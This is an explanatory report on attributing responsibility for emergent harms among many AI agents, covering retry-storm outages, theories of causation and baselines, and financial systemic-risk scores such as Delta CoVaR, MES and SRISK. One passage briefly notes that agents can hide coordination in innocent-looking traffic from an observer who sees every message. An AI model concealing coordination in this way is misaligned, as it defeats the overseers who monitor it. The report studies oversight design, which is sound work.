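# Attributing responsibility for emergent harms among many interacting AI agents

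## Why harm from many interacting agents has no obvious owner

Attribution means assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the AI agents, and the people behind them, whose actions produced it. This definition follows *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. When one agent causes harm on its own, attribution mostly involves reading the logs. It is harder when many agents interact, because the harm can come from the way their actions combine, even if every agent did what its makers intended.

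An agent here is an AI system that takes actions in a shared environment. Each running deployment counts as one agent, so two firms running copies of the same software have two agents. In most current agents, a large language model plans a step, then software carries it out and returns the result to the model before the next step. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent. The developer, often someone else, is the company that built the underlying model. Emergent harm arises from the interaction of several agents, none of which would have produced it alone. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use "emergent" similarly, for behaviour of a whole system that nobody can explain from its parts individually.

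### A queue that does not drain

A clear example comes from ordinary cloud software. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second on average, with clients that send 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then drops back to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue is still full and the server is doing almost no useful work.

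The server handles 10 requests a second, so a request that joins the queue behind 90 others waits about 9 seconds. By then the client has already sent a copy. The server processes the stale request while the copy waits further back and goes stale too. With three retries, each piece of work can become four requests, which makes up to 38 a second against a capacity of 10. Even though the original surge is over, the retries keep the queue long enough to cause more retries.

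Now suppose the clients are 95 AI agents, each owned by a different company and sending one request every ten seconds. Each agent's retry rule is sensible, because retrying lets software survive small faults. Removing any one agent lowers the load from 9.5 to 9.4 requests a second, which is unlikely to change much. Alvaro and colleagues found that cutting arrivals to 8 a second clears the queue quickly. Here, that would mean stopping any fifteen of the 95 agents.

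Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning one that outlasts whatever triggered it. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that each component responds to a shock in a way that would restore order if it were alone, but that upsets another component. In their model of the retry problem, the failure goes away if the clients wait longer after each failed attempt, and it can also go away if the server handles new requests before repeated ones. So one could blame either the clients or the server, and the system's dynamics don't determine which is at fault.

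*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, in which retries sustained more than half. In *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices*, Padhi (2026) expects the risk to grow as companies hand operations to AI. An AI system can respond to a problem exactly as designed and still help overload a service that other systems are also retrying.

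Real incidents are less clear-cut than the model. On August 17, 2026, the code-hosting service GitHub had an outage of more than seven and a half hours. Traffic reached a new peak, a component in one data centre failed to scale with it, and client retries then multiplied the traffic to an authentication service and slowed the recovery. GitHub's availability report for that month (2026) traced the retries to a latent bug, so not everyone had kept to specification. In April, GitHub (2026) had named agent-driven programming as the main driver of its growth, and by August monthly commits (saved changes to code) had risen from 1.4 to 2.9 billion. Yet GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) blamed the company's own failure to add capacity in time, and treated the growth as an explanation but not an excuse. Agents probably helped to cause the outage, in the sense that less traffic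 would have avoided it. The post does not blame the agents' operators, and it is not obvious that it should have.

People also sometimes blame AI agents for harms the agents did not cause. In November 2026, bank customers, airline passengers and email users in the United States lost service within days of one another, and many people online blamed AI agents. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collects explanations that have little in common: a software bug at Chase, a flood of network traffic onto old equipment at the Federal Aviation Administration, and a months-old bug combined with reduced server capacity at Microsoft. AI may have played an indirect part, since institutions were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found. But a usable method of attribution must allow for the finding that agents did not cause the harm.

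### Many hands

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects blaming only individuals, because that punishes some who could not have prevented the outcome. It also rejects blaming only the organisation, because that either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. Combining the two does not quite work either, because the harm may still be far larger than the sum of the faults after everyone has received the blame their own conduct deserves. The 95 agents are an extreme case, because their ordinary retries together caused an outage but do not add up to wrongdoing on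 that scale.

Thompson also rejects the familiar excuse that if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. If that excuses one person, it excuses each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. The excuse relies on the usual test of causation, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends a weaker test that avoids this problem. Under this test, which lawyers call NESS, a cause is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. In the queue example, any group of agents just large enough to keep the queue jammed is such a set, and every member is necessary to it. Each of the 95 agents belongs to at least one such group, so all 95 are causes. That seems right, but the test treats all 95 alike, and someone who has to divide a bill or choose whom to inspect needs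 to know how much each agent contributed.

Porter and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility: causing an outcome, having a task or duty, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. They hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but can bear neither legal nor moral responsibility. If so, after finding that an agent drove the harm, somebody must still determine which operator, developer, or other person or institution is legally or morally responsible.

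In a human organisation, someone at the top of the chain of command answers for the whole. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that systems of many agents have no equivalent. An orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, has nominal authority but little information about how its subagents reach their results. The subagents control the steps, with little information about the wider purpose.

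Responsibility is harder to assign when delegation crosses companies. An insurer might buy a claims agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model, and the agent might pass part of each claim to a repair-pricing agent that a fourth company runs. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish the model provider, the agent provider and the principal who delegates the task, all of whom influence what the agent does. They note that holding only the side of the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to subagents, liable gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. The insurer can't impose order on the whole chain either, because it controls only its own end.

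Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can also spread through a system of agents faster than a person can step in. In the simulated queue, 200 seconds of extra load was enough to start the failure. An engineer who arrives five minutes later finds only the retries, not the load that triggered them.

The third addition, shared models, has the weakest parallel in human organisations. An operator can start many agents from one specification, and many operators can build on one model, so a single flaw appears in all of those agents at once. Reid and colleagues see no equivalent in a workforce of employees who think independently. If 60 of the 95 agents run on the same model, and that model retries immediately after a particular error message, then 60 operators appear to have misconfigured their agents when the fault is actually one developer's.

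Reid and colleagues report from their consultations with industry that, as of mid-2026, few organisations connect agents to one another by design, except mainly in coding tools. Agents more often interact by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) describe threats that the structure of these systems allows but that few people have yet seen in practice. Their central claim is that individually safe agents can make up an unsafe system. They add that agents can hide coordination in traffic that looks innocent even to an observer who sees every message. If that is right, better logging will not always be enough to attribute responsibility.

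### Watching, paying and slowing

People want attribution for three purposes. They need to decide which agents to watch (oversight), who pays for the harm (liability), and which agents to limit in speed, volume or permissions while they run (throttling). These decisions require different information, so a single number per agent is unlikely to serve all three.

An overseer with ten inspectors for a thousand agents has to choose which agents to inspect before any harm has happened. A rough ranking of the agents is enough, and a few mistakes in it matter little. The overseer may also care less about past faults than about who can change the structure. This is close to Thompson's preferred remedy for the problem of many hands, which is to appoint particular people in advance to monitor an organisation's design and hold them to account if they leave a known defect in place.

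Liability comes afterwards. The shares have to be defensible to the people who pay them, and presumably they should add up to the loss.

Throttling happens within seconds or minutes, and the choice of which agent to slow depends on what the system will do next, and hardly at all on blame. On August 26, 2026, when a shared database was overloaded, GitHub's engineers limited incoming events by hand, set the limits slightly too high at first, and then raised them step by step as the database recovered. They didn't need to know whose events had overloaded it. Similarly, in the queue of 95 agents, slowing any one of an enormous number of different groups of fifteen would restore service, but there is no evident answer to who should pay.

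### The precedent in finance

Bank regulators faced a version of this problem in 2008. Until then they had mostly supervised banks one at a time, checking whether each had enough capital to absorb its own losses. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The next day the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold many banks protection against defaults. Its collapse would have passed large losses on to them. Regulators now needed to know which firms endangered others, as well as which were fragile. In 2010 a US law, the Dodd-Frank Act, set up a council with the power to single out firms that endangered others. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published a first list of 29 banks that would have to hold extra capital because of the damage their failure could do.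 Economists also used market data to build scores for identifying such firms, including Delta CoVaR, marginal expected shortfall (MES) and SRISK.

An agent's contribution is how much it adds to the risk or harm of the whole system, and its exposure is how much it suffers when the whole system is in distress. An agent can be high on one and low on the other. Suppose one agent on the jammed server does overnight bookkeeping. It retries hundreds of times and loses nothing if the answer comes at dawn. Another agent sends one request an hour to confirm a hospital delivery that cannot wait. The bookkeeping agent has a high contribution and almost no exposure, and the delivery agent has the reverse. An overseer who looked only at which agents get hurt would watch the delivery agent and miss the bookkeeping agent, which adds far more to the jam.

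Finance is the nearest precedent because it too has many separately owned actors, overseen by authorities that can inspect, charge or restrain them. These actors depend on one another through contracts and often hold the same assets. Finance also has risk scores that have been through real crises. The fit is far from perfect, partly because agents lack the published accounts and daily share prices that large banks have. Darius and colleagues, who trace the term "systemic risk" to finance, also caution that a financial collapse has a pattern of interaction that probably will not occur in any other field. A financial score is therefore worth borrowing only where the links between agents resemble the links it was built for.

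The scores use several statistics, including volatility, which is the size of a quantity's typical swings around its average. Analysts usually measure it by the standard deviation. An agent that alternates between 9 and 11 errors a day and one that alternates between 0 and 20 both average 10, but the first has a volatility of 1 and the second has a volatility of 10.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two agents each fail on one day in ten, they will both fail on the same day about one day in a hundred if their failures are independent (correlation 0), and one day in ten if they always fail on the same days (correlation 1).

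Beta is how much one member of a system moves, on average, when the whole system moves by one unit. It equals the correlation between the two, multiplied by the member's volatility and divided by the system's. If a share has a volatility of 3%, the market has a volatility of 1%, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the share's beta is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 1 = 1.5. When the market falls by 2%, the share therefore falls by 3% on average. Beta is the same whether the share causes the market to fall or the market causes the share to fall, which is a large part of why contribution is harder to measure than exposure.

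The last two statistics concern only bad days. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a system has only a stated small probability, such as 5%, of exceeding. Suppose a system loses at most $10,000 on the best 95 of 100 days, reaching that amount at least once, and loses $12,000, $15,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $73,000 on the other five. Its 5% VaR is $10,000. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, here the five worst days, which average $30,000. If the worst day had cost $573,000 instead, the VaR would still be $10,000, but the ES would rise to $130,000.

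## What must be fixed before anyone's share can be computed

Suppose the system that lost $30,000 on an average bad day consists of AI agents. Before anyone can say how much of that loss belongs to one agent, someone has to choose what counts as one party, which losses count, what to assume the party did instead, whether to look forward or back, and whether the shares must add up to the whole. Any of these choices can change the answer. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) surveys methods of dividing blame among agents and concludes that none is best for every purpose, because the properties people want from them conflict. The choices therefore have to depend on what the shares will be used for.

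### The unit

In the jammed queue, stopping one of the 95 agents would probably change nothing, while stopping 15 would clear it. If one company ran 20 of them, each would get a score near zero when scored separately, even though stopping all 20 would clear the queue. The same would hold for a developer whose model ran in 60 of the agents. An operator who knows that an overseer scores agents separately can lower every score by splitting the same work among more agents.

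Counting agents is hard. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home user who lets an AI agent speed up the internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and work with small open-source agents that probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the swarm used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the route. If each running deployment is one agent, the original and its copies make eighteen, but the FBI can't tell from that count whom to charge.

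Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identification, which ties each act to a human, from "thick" identification, which picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals of its own. Thin identification is enough to charge a person for the harm. They argue that the law will also need thick identification to penalise the AI itself where no human could have foreseen or prevented the act. They assume that penalties would deter AI agents, which is still a prediction. Throttling requires neither kind, since a platform can slow a process through its access key without knowing who owns it.

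The unit can also be smaller than an agent. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) contrasts an event-oriented view with an agent-oriented one. On the event-oriented view, the analyst looks for the events on which the outcome depended, such as one wrong message between two agents. This suits an engineer who wants to repair a fault. The agent-oriented view also considers what each agent knew, what it was trying to do, and what it could have done alone or with others. For example, if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who was hidden by a building, the car may have an excuse, unless it could have got the pedestrian's location from another car or a roadside camera.

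Courts need a person or a company to hold liable. Gabison and Xian explain that under US law, an agent's provider may be liable for a defective product. The principal may be liable for choosing or supervising the agent carelessly, or in the way an employer is liable for its staff. They expect the complaint against the principal to shift from careless choice to careless supervision once the first agent starts picking other agents. The available records also limit who or what can be assigned a share. Srinivasan (2026) points out that when agents from three companies pass a task along, perhaps no human chose that combination, and that without a record of each handoff, a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

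### The harm

Suppose one agent's retries crowd out 1,000 newsletter requests, and another's crowd out only the request confirming the hospital delivery. The first agent did a thousand times as much harm if harm is measured in failed requests, but the second probably did more if it is measured in damage to people.

Even with an agreed measure of harm to one person, adding up the harms can miss how they are distributed. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures one person's harm as the shortfall from a default level of welfare, or from the best level any alternative would have given, if that is lower. If the customary tip is $20 but a customer has only $5 and leaves $1, the waiter's harm is $4, not $19. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, but one hits people at random and the other hits only members of a poor minority. The sums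 are equal, but most people would object more to the second policy.

Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty whenever the average harm in a group named in advance exceeds the population's average by a set amount. This complicates attribution because two agents might each harm a group slightly, with only their combined effect crossing the threshold. The penalty is then itself an emergent harm that must be divided between them.

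The ranking also depends on whether all losses count or only extreme ones. Suppose agent A costs the system $100 every day, while agent B costs it $20,000 on one day in 500 and nothing on the others. B averages $40 a day, so A looks worse. But over 1,000 days, B's two disasters fall among the ten worst days, and on those ten days B costs $4,000 on average while A costs $100. An overseer who uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, would therefore watch B. That seems right if a $20,000 loss could bring the system down, but not if the system can easily absorb it.

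One could instead weight rare outcomes as people do in practice. Beckers and colleagues discuss such weights, and note that people ignore a one-in-a-million chance of death when they drive but are alarmed by the same chance from poison gas. These weights describe how people react, but they are a doubtful guide for an overseer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

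### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's absence, which means removing the agent and measuring how much harm remains. This works for a client that only sends requests, but it works badly for an agent whose job is to prevent harm. A fraud-checking agent that misses half of all fraud reduces harm compared with having no checker, but increases it compared with a careful checker that misses a tenth.

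In *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), harm can't be calculated until someone chooses a default action. If a doctor withholds the standard treatment and the patient dies, the natural default is giving that treatment, so the expected harm is above zero. For a passer-by who has no duty to the patient and also does nothing, the natural default is doing nothing, so the harm is zero. The paper leaves the choice of default to whoever is assessing the harm.

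The choice of default can change whether a treatment counts as harmful. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 20% of patients die. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues reject this default because it implies that a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. They instead take a cure as the standard and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 2 then harms 20% of patients, and treatment 1 harms the 16% who died but would have been cured by treatment 2. Both methods rank treatment 2 as more harmful, but someone billing for harm would charge nothing for treatment 1 under the first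 method and a substantial amount under the second.

With several agents, changing the baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose a server can handle 10 requests a second. Agent A sends 7 and agent B sends 5, so the server crashes, costing $10,000.

- Take an equal split as the baseline, 5 requests each. If A had sent 5, the total would have been 10 and the server would have survived. B did send 5, so replacing B by its baseline changes nothing. A is to blame for the whole $10,000.
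- Take each agent's usual volume as the baseline, 7 for A and 3 for B. Now replacing A changes nothing. If B had sent 3, the total would have been 10 and the server would have survived. B is to blame for the whole $10,000.

Both baselines are reasonable, and either would have kept the server up if everyone had followed it. A contract, or a rule the server's owner had published beforehand, could settle which one is right, but no log of requests can.

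George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, found the same kind of reversal in simulated traffic. A car's absence doesn't work as a baseline there, because a car on the road affects others even by standing still. They instead prescribe a default move for each car and require that no cars collide if all follow their defaults. A car's score is the fraction by which its actual move, compared with its default, reduces the number of safe moves open to another car.

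In one of their cases, two cars stand in a single lane with one empty cell between them, and both move forward one cell. If the default is to stay put, the rear car's move leaves the front car 5 safe moves instead of 6, for a score of (6 − 5) ÷ 6 = 0.17. The front car's move leaves the rear car 5 safe moves instead of 4, for a score of −0.25. So the rear car restricts the front car. If the default is to keep moving two cells at a time, the scores swap, and the front car restricts the rear car.

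The choice of default can therefore largely determine the verdict. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025), the possible defaults range from keeping the same speed and direction to following a formal duty of care for vehicles. Traffic has long had such rules, but few exist so far for AI agents. One way around this gap is to use the safest available action as the default, as Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do in *Who is Responsible?*, though they acknowledge that this leaves out law and custom.

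Under a stricter test, a party is responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) applies this test to a collision between a car and a lorry. Once the car's driver braked, the two would have collided whatever the lorry driver did, so the lorry driver is not responsible. But the test seems too strict for harm from many agents. None of the 95 agents could have guaranteed a working queue, so none would be responsible, whereas all 95 are causes under the NESS test.

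### The time

The harm an action caused can differ a lot from the harm one should have expected from it. Before anyone takes treatment 2, the chance that it will kill a patient who would have recovered untreated is 10%. After a patient takes it, the chance that it did so is 50% if the patient dies and zero if the patient recovers. Similarly, an agent that takes large risks and has been lucky has caused no harm, even though its expected harm is high. An overseer should mostly care about expected harm, while a court awarding damages should mostly care about the harm caused.

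Assigning responsibility after the fact still requires a model, because a log records what the agents did but not what would have happened otherwise. Forecasting responsibility also requires probabilities for what the other agents will do. The formula may be the same in both cases. For example, George and colleagues apply their traffic score both to moves that cars have already made and to moves that a car is considering.

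In the queue example, suppose the 200-second surge came from one company's batch job, which has since finished. That job started the failure, so it belongs in an account of the past, but it is irrelevant to an engineer deciding what to slow down now because it is no longer sending anything.

A score that predicts harm well may also become less accurate once it is in use, because operators who know how responsibility is assigned may change what their agents do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents should choose their strategies if they know how responsibility will be assigned to them.

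### Whether the shares add up

Suppose two agents overload a server, and the outage costs $100,000. An agent's removal score is the loss that removing it alone would have prevented. If either agent could have caused the outage by itself, both scores are zero. If the outage required both agents, each scores $100,000, for a total of $200,000. Neither total matches the loss. The Shapley value, which averages the harm an agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join, gives each agent $50,000 in both cases.

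Whether shares of responsibility should add up to the whole harm depends on their purpose. For compensation they should, because a victim who lost $100,000 should not receive nothing or $200,000. Blame, however, is not a fixed total to be divided. If two operators each knowingly do something sufficient to crash a hospital's server, neither is less blameworthy because the other did it too. In Thompson's problem of many hands, by contrast, the individual faults together fall short of the harm.

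Financial regulators had a practical reason to want shares that add up to the total. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) notes that regulators have to set their tools for the whole system but apply them to one institution at a time. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (2010) uses game theory to produce shares that add up exactly to the system-wide risk.

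Forcing the agents' shares to sum to a fixed total can also hide other causes. Niu and colleagues scale their scores so that the vehicles' shares total 1, which leaves nothing for a badly designed road. Dividing GitHub's August outage this way among its users' agents would assign them all of the responsibility, even though GitHub blamed its own lack of capacity. The method has to either include the platform as a party or allow a remainder that belongs to no agent. Where exact shares don't matter, an analyst can score several agents together, as *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) does by extending the traffic score to groups.

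### What oversight, liability and throttling need

The liability entries in the table below describe the usual case. Under strict product liability, as Gabison and Xian explain, courts do not consider how careful the manufacturer was, so the natural baseline is the same product without the defect. The shares do not always have to be computed before the victim collects. Srinivasan lists joint and several liability as one option, under which the victim can recover the full amount from any one of the companies and leave them to divide it among themselves. For throttling, the baseline is the agent running at the lower limit, because that is the change the engineer can make.

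| Choice | Oversight | Liability | Throttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Operator or shared model, since one inspection can then cover many agents | Operator, developer or other party that can legally owe money | Running agent, or all agents behind one access key |
| Harm | Expected losses, with extra attention to extreme ones | Losses the victims suffered and the law recognises | Losses the system faces in the next seconds or minutes |
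| Baseline | Safe ordinary behaviour | What a careful operator or developer would have done | The same agent, slowed or with fewer permissions |
| Time | Forecast over weeks or months | Account of a past event | Forecast from the present moment |
| Adding up | Unnecessary, since a rough ranking is enough | Usually necessary, with the damages as the total | Unnecessary, but the joint effect of slowing several agents matters |

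## Scores based on who suffers when whom is in distress

An overseer who worries about extreme losses wants to know how each member of a system behaves when things go badly. The financial scores measure this by conditioning on distress, which means taking one party's bad days and checking how another party did on them. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, compute four such scores for US financial firms, going back to 1927 for all but SRISK. The scores differ mainly in whose distress they condition on.

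| Score | Whose distress sets the condition | Whose loss the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delta CoVaR | One member's | The system's |
| Exposure Delta CoVaR | The system's | One member's |
| Marginal expected shortfall (MES) | The system's | One member's |
| SRISK | The whole market's, in a severe fall | One member's, compared with the capital it has to hold |

Delta CoVaR therefore looks like a measure of contribution, and the other three look like measures of exposure. But the economists who devised MES and SRISK present them as measures of contribution. Whether that is right depends on how the harm arises.

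### Delta CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR* (2016), ask how much the system's value at risk rises when one member goes from its normal state to distress. CoVaR, with "Co" for conditional, is the system's VaR given the state of that member. The score is the difference between two CoVaRs:

Delta CoVaR of member i = (system's VaR when i's loss equals i's own VaR) − (system's VaR when i's loss equals i's median loss)

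Suppose the system has a 5% chance of losing more than 3% of its value in weeks when a bank has its median return, and a 5% chance of losing more than 7% in weeks when the bank's loss is at its own 5% VaR. The bank's Delta CoVaR is the difference, 4 percentage points.

Each member's distress is defined as a quantile of its own losses because a fixed loss would be unfair to cautious members. A reckless bank might lose 10% in a week twice a year, and a careful one once a decade. If a 10% loss counted as distress for both, the careful bank could look more dangerous merely because such a loss is rarer and more extreme for it.

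Hardly any weeks have a loss exactly equal to the bank's VaR, so Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate the score with a quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits a line through the average system loss at each level of the bank's loss. A quantile regression at the 5% level fits a line that about 5% of the weeks lie above. It does this by penalising a point above the line 19 times as heavily as a point the same distance below. The height of the line is the CoVaR, so the score is the slope times the distance the bank moves:

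Delta CoVaR of i = slope × (i's VaR − i's median loss)

With a slope of 0.4, a VaR of 10% and a median loss of zero, this gives the 4 points above.

Adrian and Brunnermeier use weekly losses on the shares of 1,823 US banks, brokers, insurers and real estate companies from 1971 to mid-2013. To let risk change over time, they add seven market conditions from the previous week to the regressions, such as share price volatility and the extra interest that riskier companies pay. They require at least 260 weeks of data for each firm. Even the longest history, 2,209 weeks, contains only about 110 weeks in the worst 5% and 22 in the worst 1%.

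Because there are so few extreme weeks, a single bad period can change a firm's score a lot. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore also predict the score from characteristics they can measure more reliably, including the firm's size, leverage (assets relative to equity) and reliance on short-term debt. They predict a dollar version of the score, which is Delta CoVaR multiplied by the market value of the firm's shares.

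### Reversing the condition

Exposure Delta CoVaR is the rise in a member's own VaR when the system goes from its median state to distress. The estimation is the same as for Delta CoVaR, with the member and the system swapped.

Adrian and Brunnermeier illustrate the difference with a venture capital firm, whose returns depend mostly on the luck of its own investments. The firm probably suffers in a financial crisis, so its exposure is high. But its bad weeks are only weak evidence that the rest of the system is in trouble, so its Delta CoVaR is low.

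Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, derive simple formulas for the case where all returns follow a normal distribution. At the 5% level they are:

- Delta CoVaR = 1.645 × correlation with the system × system's volatility
- Exposure Delta CoVaR = 1.645 × correlation with the system × member's volatility

Suppose the system's volatility is 2%. The venture firm has a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.3 with the system, while a large bank has 3% and 0.9. The venture firm's exposure is 4.9%, slightly above the bank's 4.4%, but its Delta CoVaR is only 1.0%, against 3.0% for the bank. An overseer who used the exposure version to find dangerous firms would wrongly start with the venture firm.

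### Marginal expected shortfall

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is a member's average loss in the system's worst cases. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, took it from the way a bank divides its risk among its trading desks and applied it to a financial system made up of banks. It is easy to estimate by averaging a firm's return over the market's worst 5% of days in a year, about 12 trading days. In the year to June 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns lost an average of 3.15% on such days.

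The same calculation works for the system of agents whose five worst days in 100 cost $30,000 on average. Suppose it has three agents, and the losses fell on them as follows.

| Day | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 | $7,000 | $13,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
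| 5 | $8,000 | $59,000 | $6,000 | $73,000 |
| Average | $6,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |

The agents' averages sum to the system's expected shortfall because they all cover the same five days. For firms, whose losses are percentages, each MES first has to be multiplied by the firm's weight in the system. If w is a firm's weight and r its return, then:

System's ES = −(sum over all firms of w × average r on the system's worst days)

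Differentiating with respect to one firm's weight gives minus that firm's average return on those days, which is its MES. So MES is the rate at which the system's expected shortfall grows as the firm gains weight. Changing the weight can also change which days count as the worst, but the days that swap places have almost identical system losses, so the swap makes no difference for a small change. In the example, if agent B did 1% more of everything and its losses grew by 1%, the system's average loss on bad days would rise by $160, or 1% of B's $16,000.

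This holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. It also counts each loss against the agent that incurred it, even if another agent caused it. If agent C flooded a tool that B relied on and so caused most of B's $59,000 loss on the fifth day, B's MES would still include the whole loss.

Delta CoVaR scores do not add up in this way, because each member's score is based on that member's own bad weeks rather than a common set. Adrian and Brunnermeier also want splitting a large bank into identical pieces to leave each piece with the original bank's score. If a bank splits into ten such pieces, they all get into trouble together, so each has the original Delta CoVaR and the ten scores sum to ten times the old one. This can be an advantage for oversight, since an operator could not lower its agents' scores by spreading the same work over more identical copies.

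Weighting by size makes the scores add up to the total for identical pieces, but not in general. Take two independent firms of equal size, each with a volatility of 2% and an average return of zero. In the normal model, the system's volatility is 1.41% and its VaR is 2.33%. Each firm has a correlation of 0.71 with the system, which gives it a Delta CoVaR of 1.65%. The plain sum is 3.29% and the size-weighted sum is 1.65%, so neither matches the system's VaR. The exposure version gives each firm 2.33%, so its size-weighted sum equals the system's VaR.

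*Closed form solutions of measures of systemic risk* (2012) finds weights that make conditional values at risk add up. In the two-firm example, those weights have to restore each firm's own volatility, which Delta CoVaR leaves out. *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence* (2013) notes that standard CoVaR matches the Shapley value only in a special case, and that in general the two do not rank institutions in the same order.

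Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011) show in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* that if correlation captures all the dependence between a firm and the market, MES is the firm's beta times the market's expected shortfall, so on any given day MES ranks firms exactly as beta does. Löffler and Raupach find that MES and exposure Delta CoVaR are nearly interchangeable in the normal model.

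The worst 12 days of an ordinary year are also much milder than a crisis. To estimate crisis losses from those days, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues assume that extreme losses follow a power law, under which very large losses are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The shock that marks a crisis is then larger than the shock that marks the worst 5% of days by a factor of (5% ÷ probability of a crisis) to the power 1/z, where z describes how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. If a crisis is a one-in-2,500-day event and z is 3, the factor is 5. They add that losses on ordinary bad days probably exclude most of the costs of financial distress itself, so simply scaling up those losses would exclude these costs too.

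### SRISK

SRISK is the amount of capital a firm would be short of if the market fell severely. Acharya, Engle and Richardson (2012), in *Capital Shortfall*, and Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, use the same formula:

SRISK = k × liabilities − (1 − k) × (1 − LRMES) × equity

Here k is the required ratio of capital to assets, which they set at 8%. Equity is the market value of the firm's shares. LRMES, or long-run MES, is the fraction of that value the firm would be expected to lose in the crisis.

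Suppose a bank has equity of 10 and liabilities of 90, so its assets are worth 100. It must hold capital equal to 8% of its assets, so it needs 8 and has a surplus of 2. In a crisis it would lose half its equity, leaving equity of 5 and assets of 95. It would then need capital of 0.08 × 95 = 7.6, so its SRISK is 7.6 − 5 = 2.6. If its expected loss were below about 22% of equity, it would have no shortfall.

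Size and leverage strongly affect SRISK. At the end of 2011, Bank of America had a market value of $56 billion, liabilities about 35 times as large, and an LRMES of 71%, which gave it an SRISK of $144 billion. JPMorgan Chase had about half the leverage but more than twice the market value, and its SRISK was $139 billion.

The hard part is estimating LRMES, because most data samples contain few crises or none. Brownlees and Engle proceed as follows:

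1. They fit a volatility model, known as GARCH, to the daily returns of the firm and of the market. Today's volatility depends on yesterday's volatility and on the size of yesterday's move, and falls count for more than rises.
2. They fit a second model, known as DCC, that lets the correlation between the firm and the market change from day to day.
3. They simulate many possible future paths for both, drawing the daily shocks from the surprises that the models left unexplained in the past.
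4. They keep only the paths on which the market falls far enough, and average the firm's loss over them.

Brownlees and Engle count a fall of more than 10% in a month as a crisis, while Acharya, Engle and Richardson use 40% in six months. They repeat the estimate every month, using only the data available by then.

Some methods estimate LRMES without simulation. Acharya, Engle and Richardson approximate it as 1 − exp(−18 × MES), where MES is the firm's average loss on days when the market falls by more than 2%. A firm that loses an average of 3.85% on such days gets an LRMES of 50%. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret re-estimate the scores each month from the latest ten years of weekly returns, and multiply a weekly MES by the square root of 24 to cover 24 weeks.

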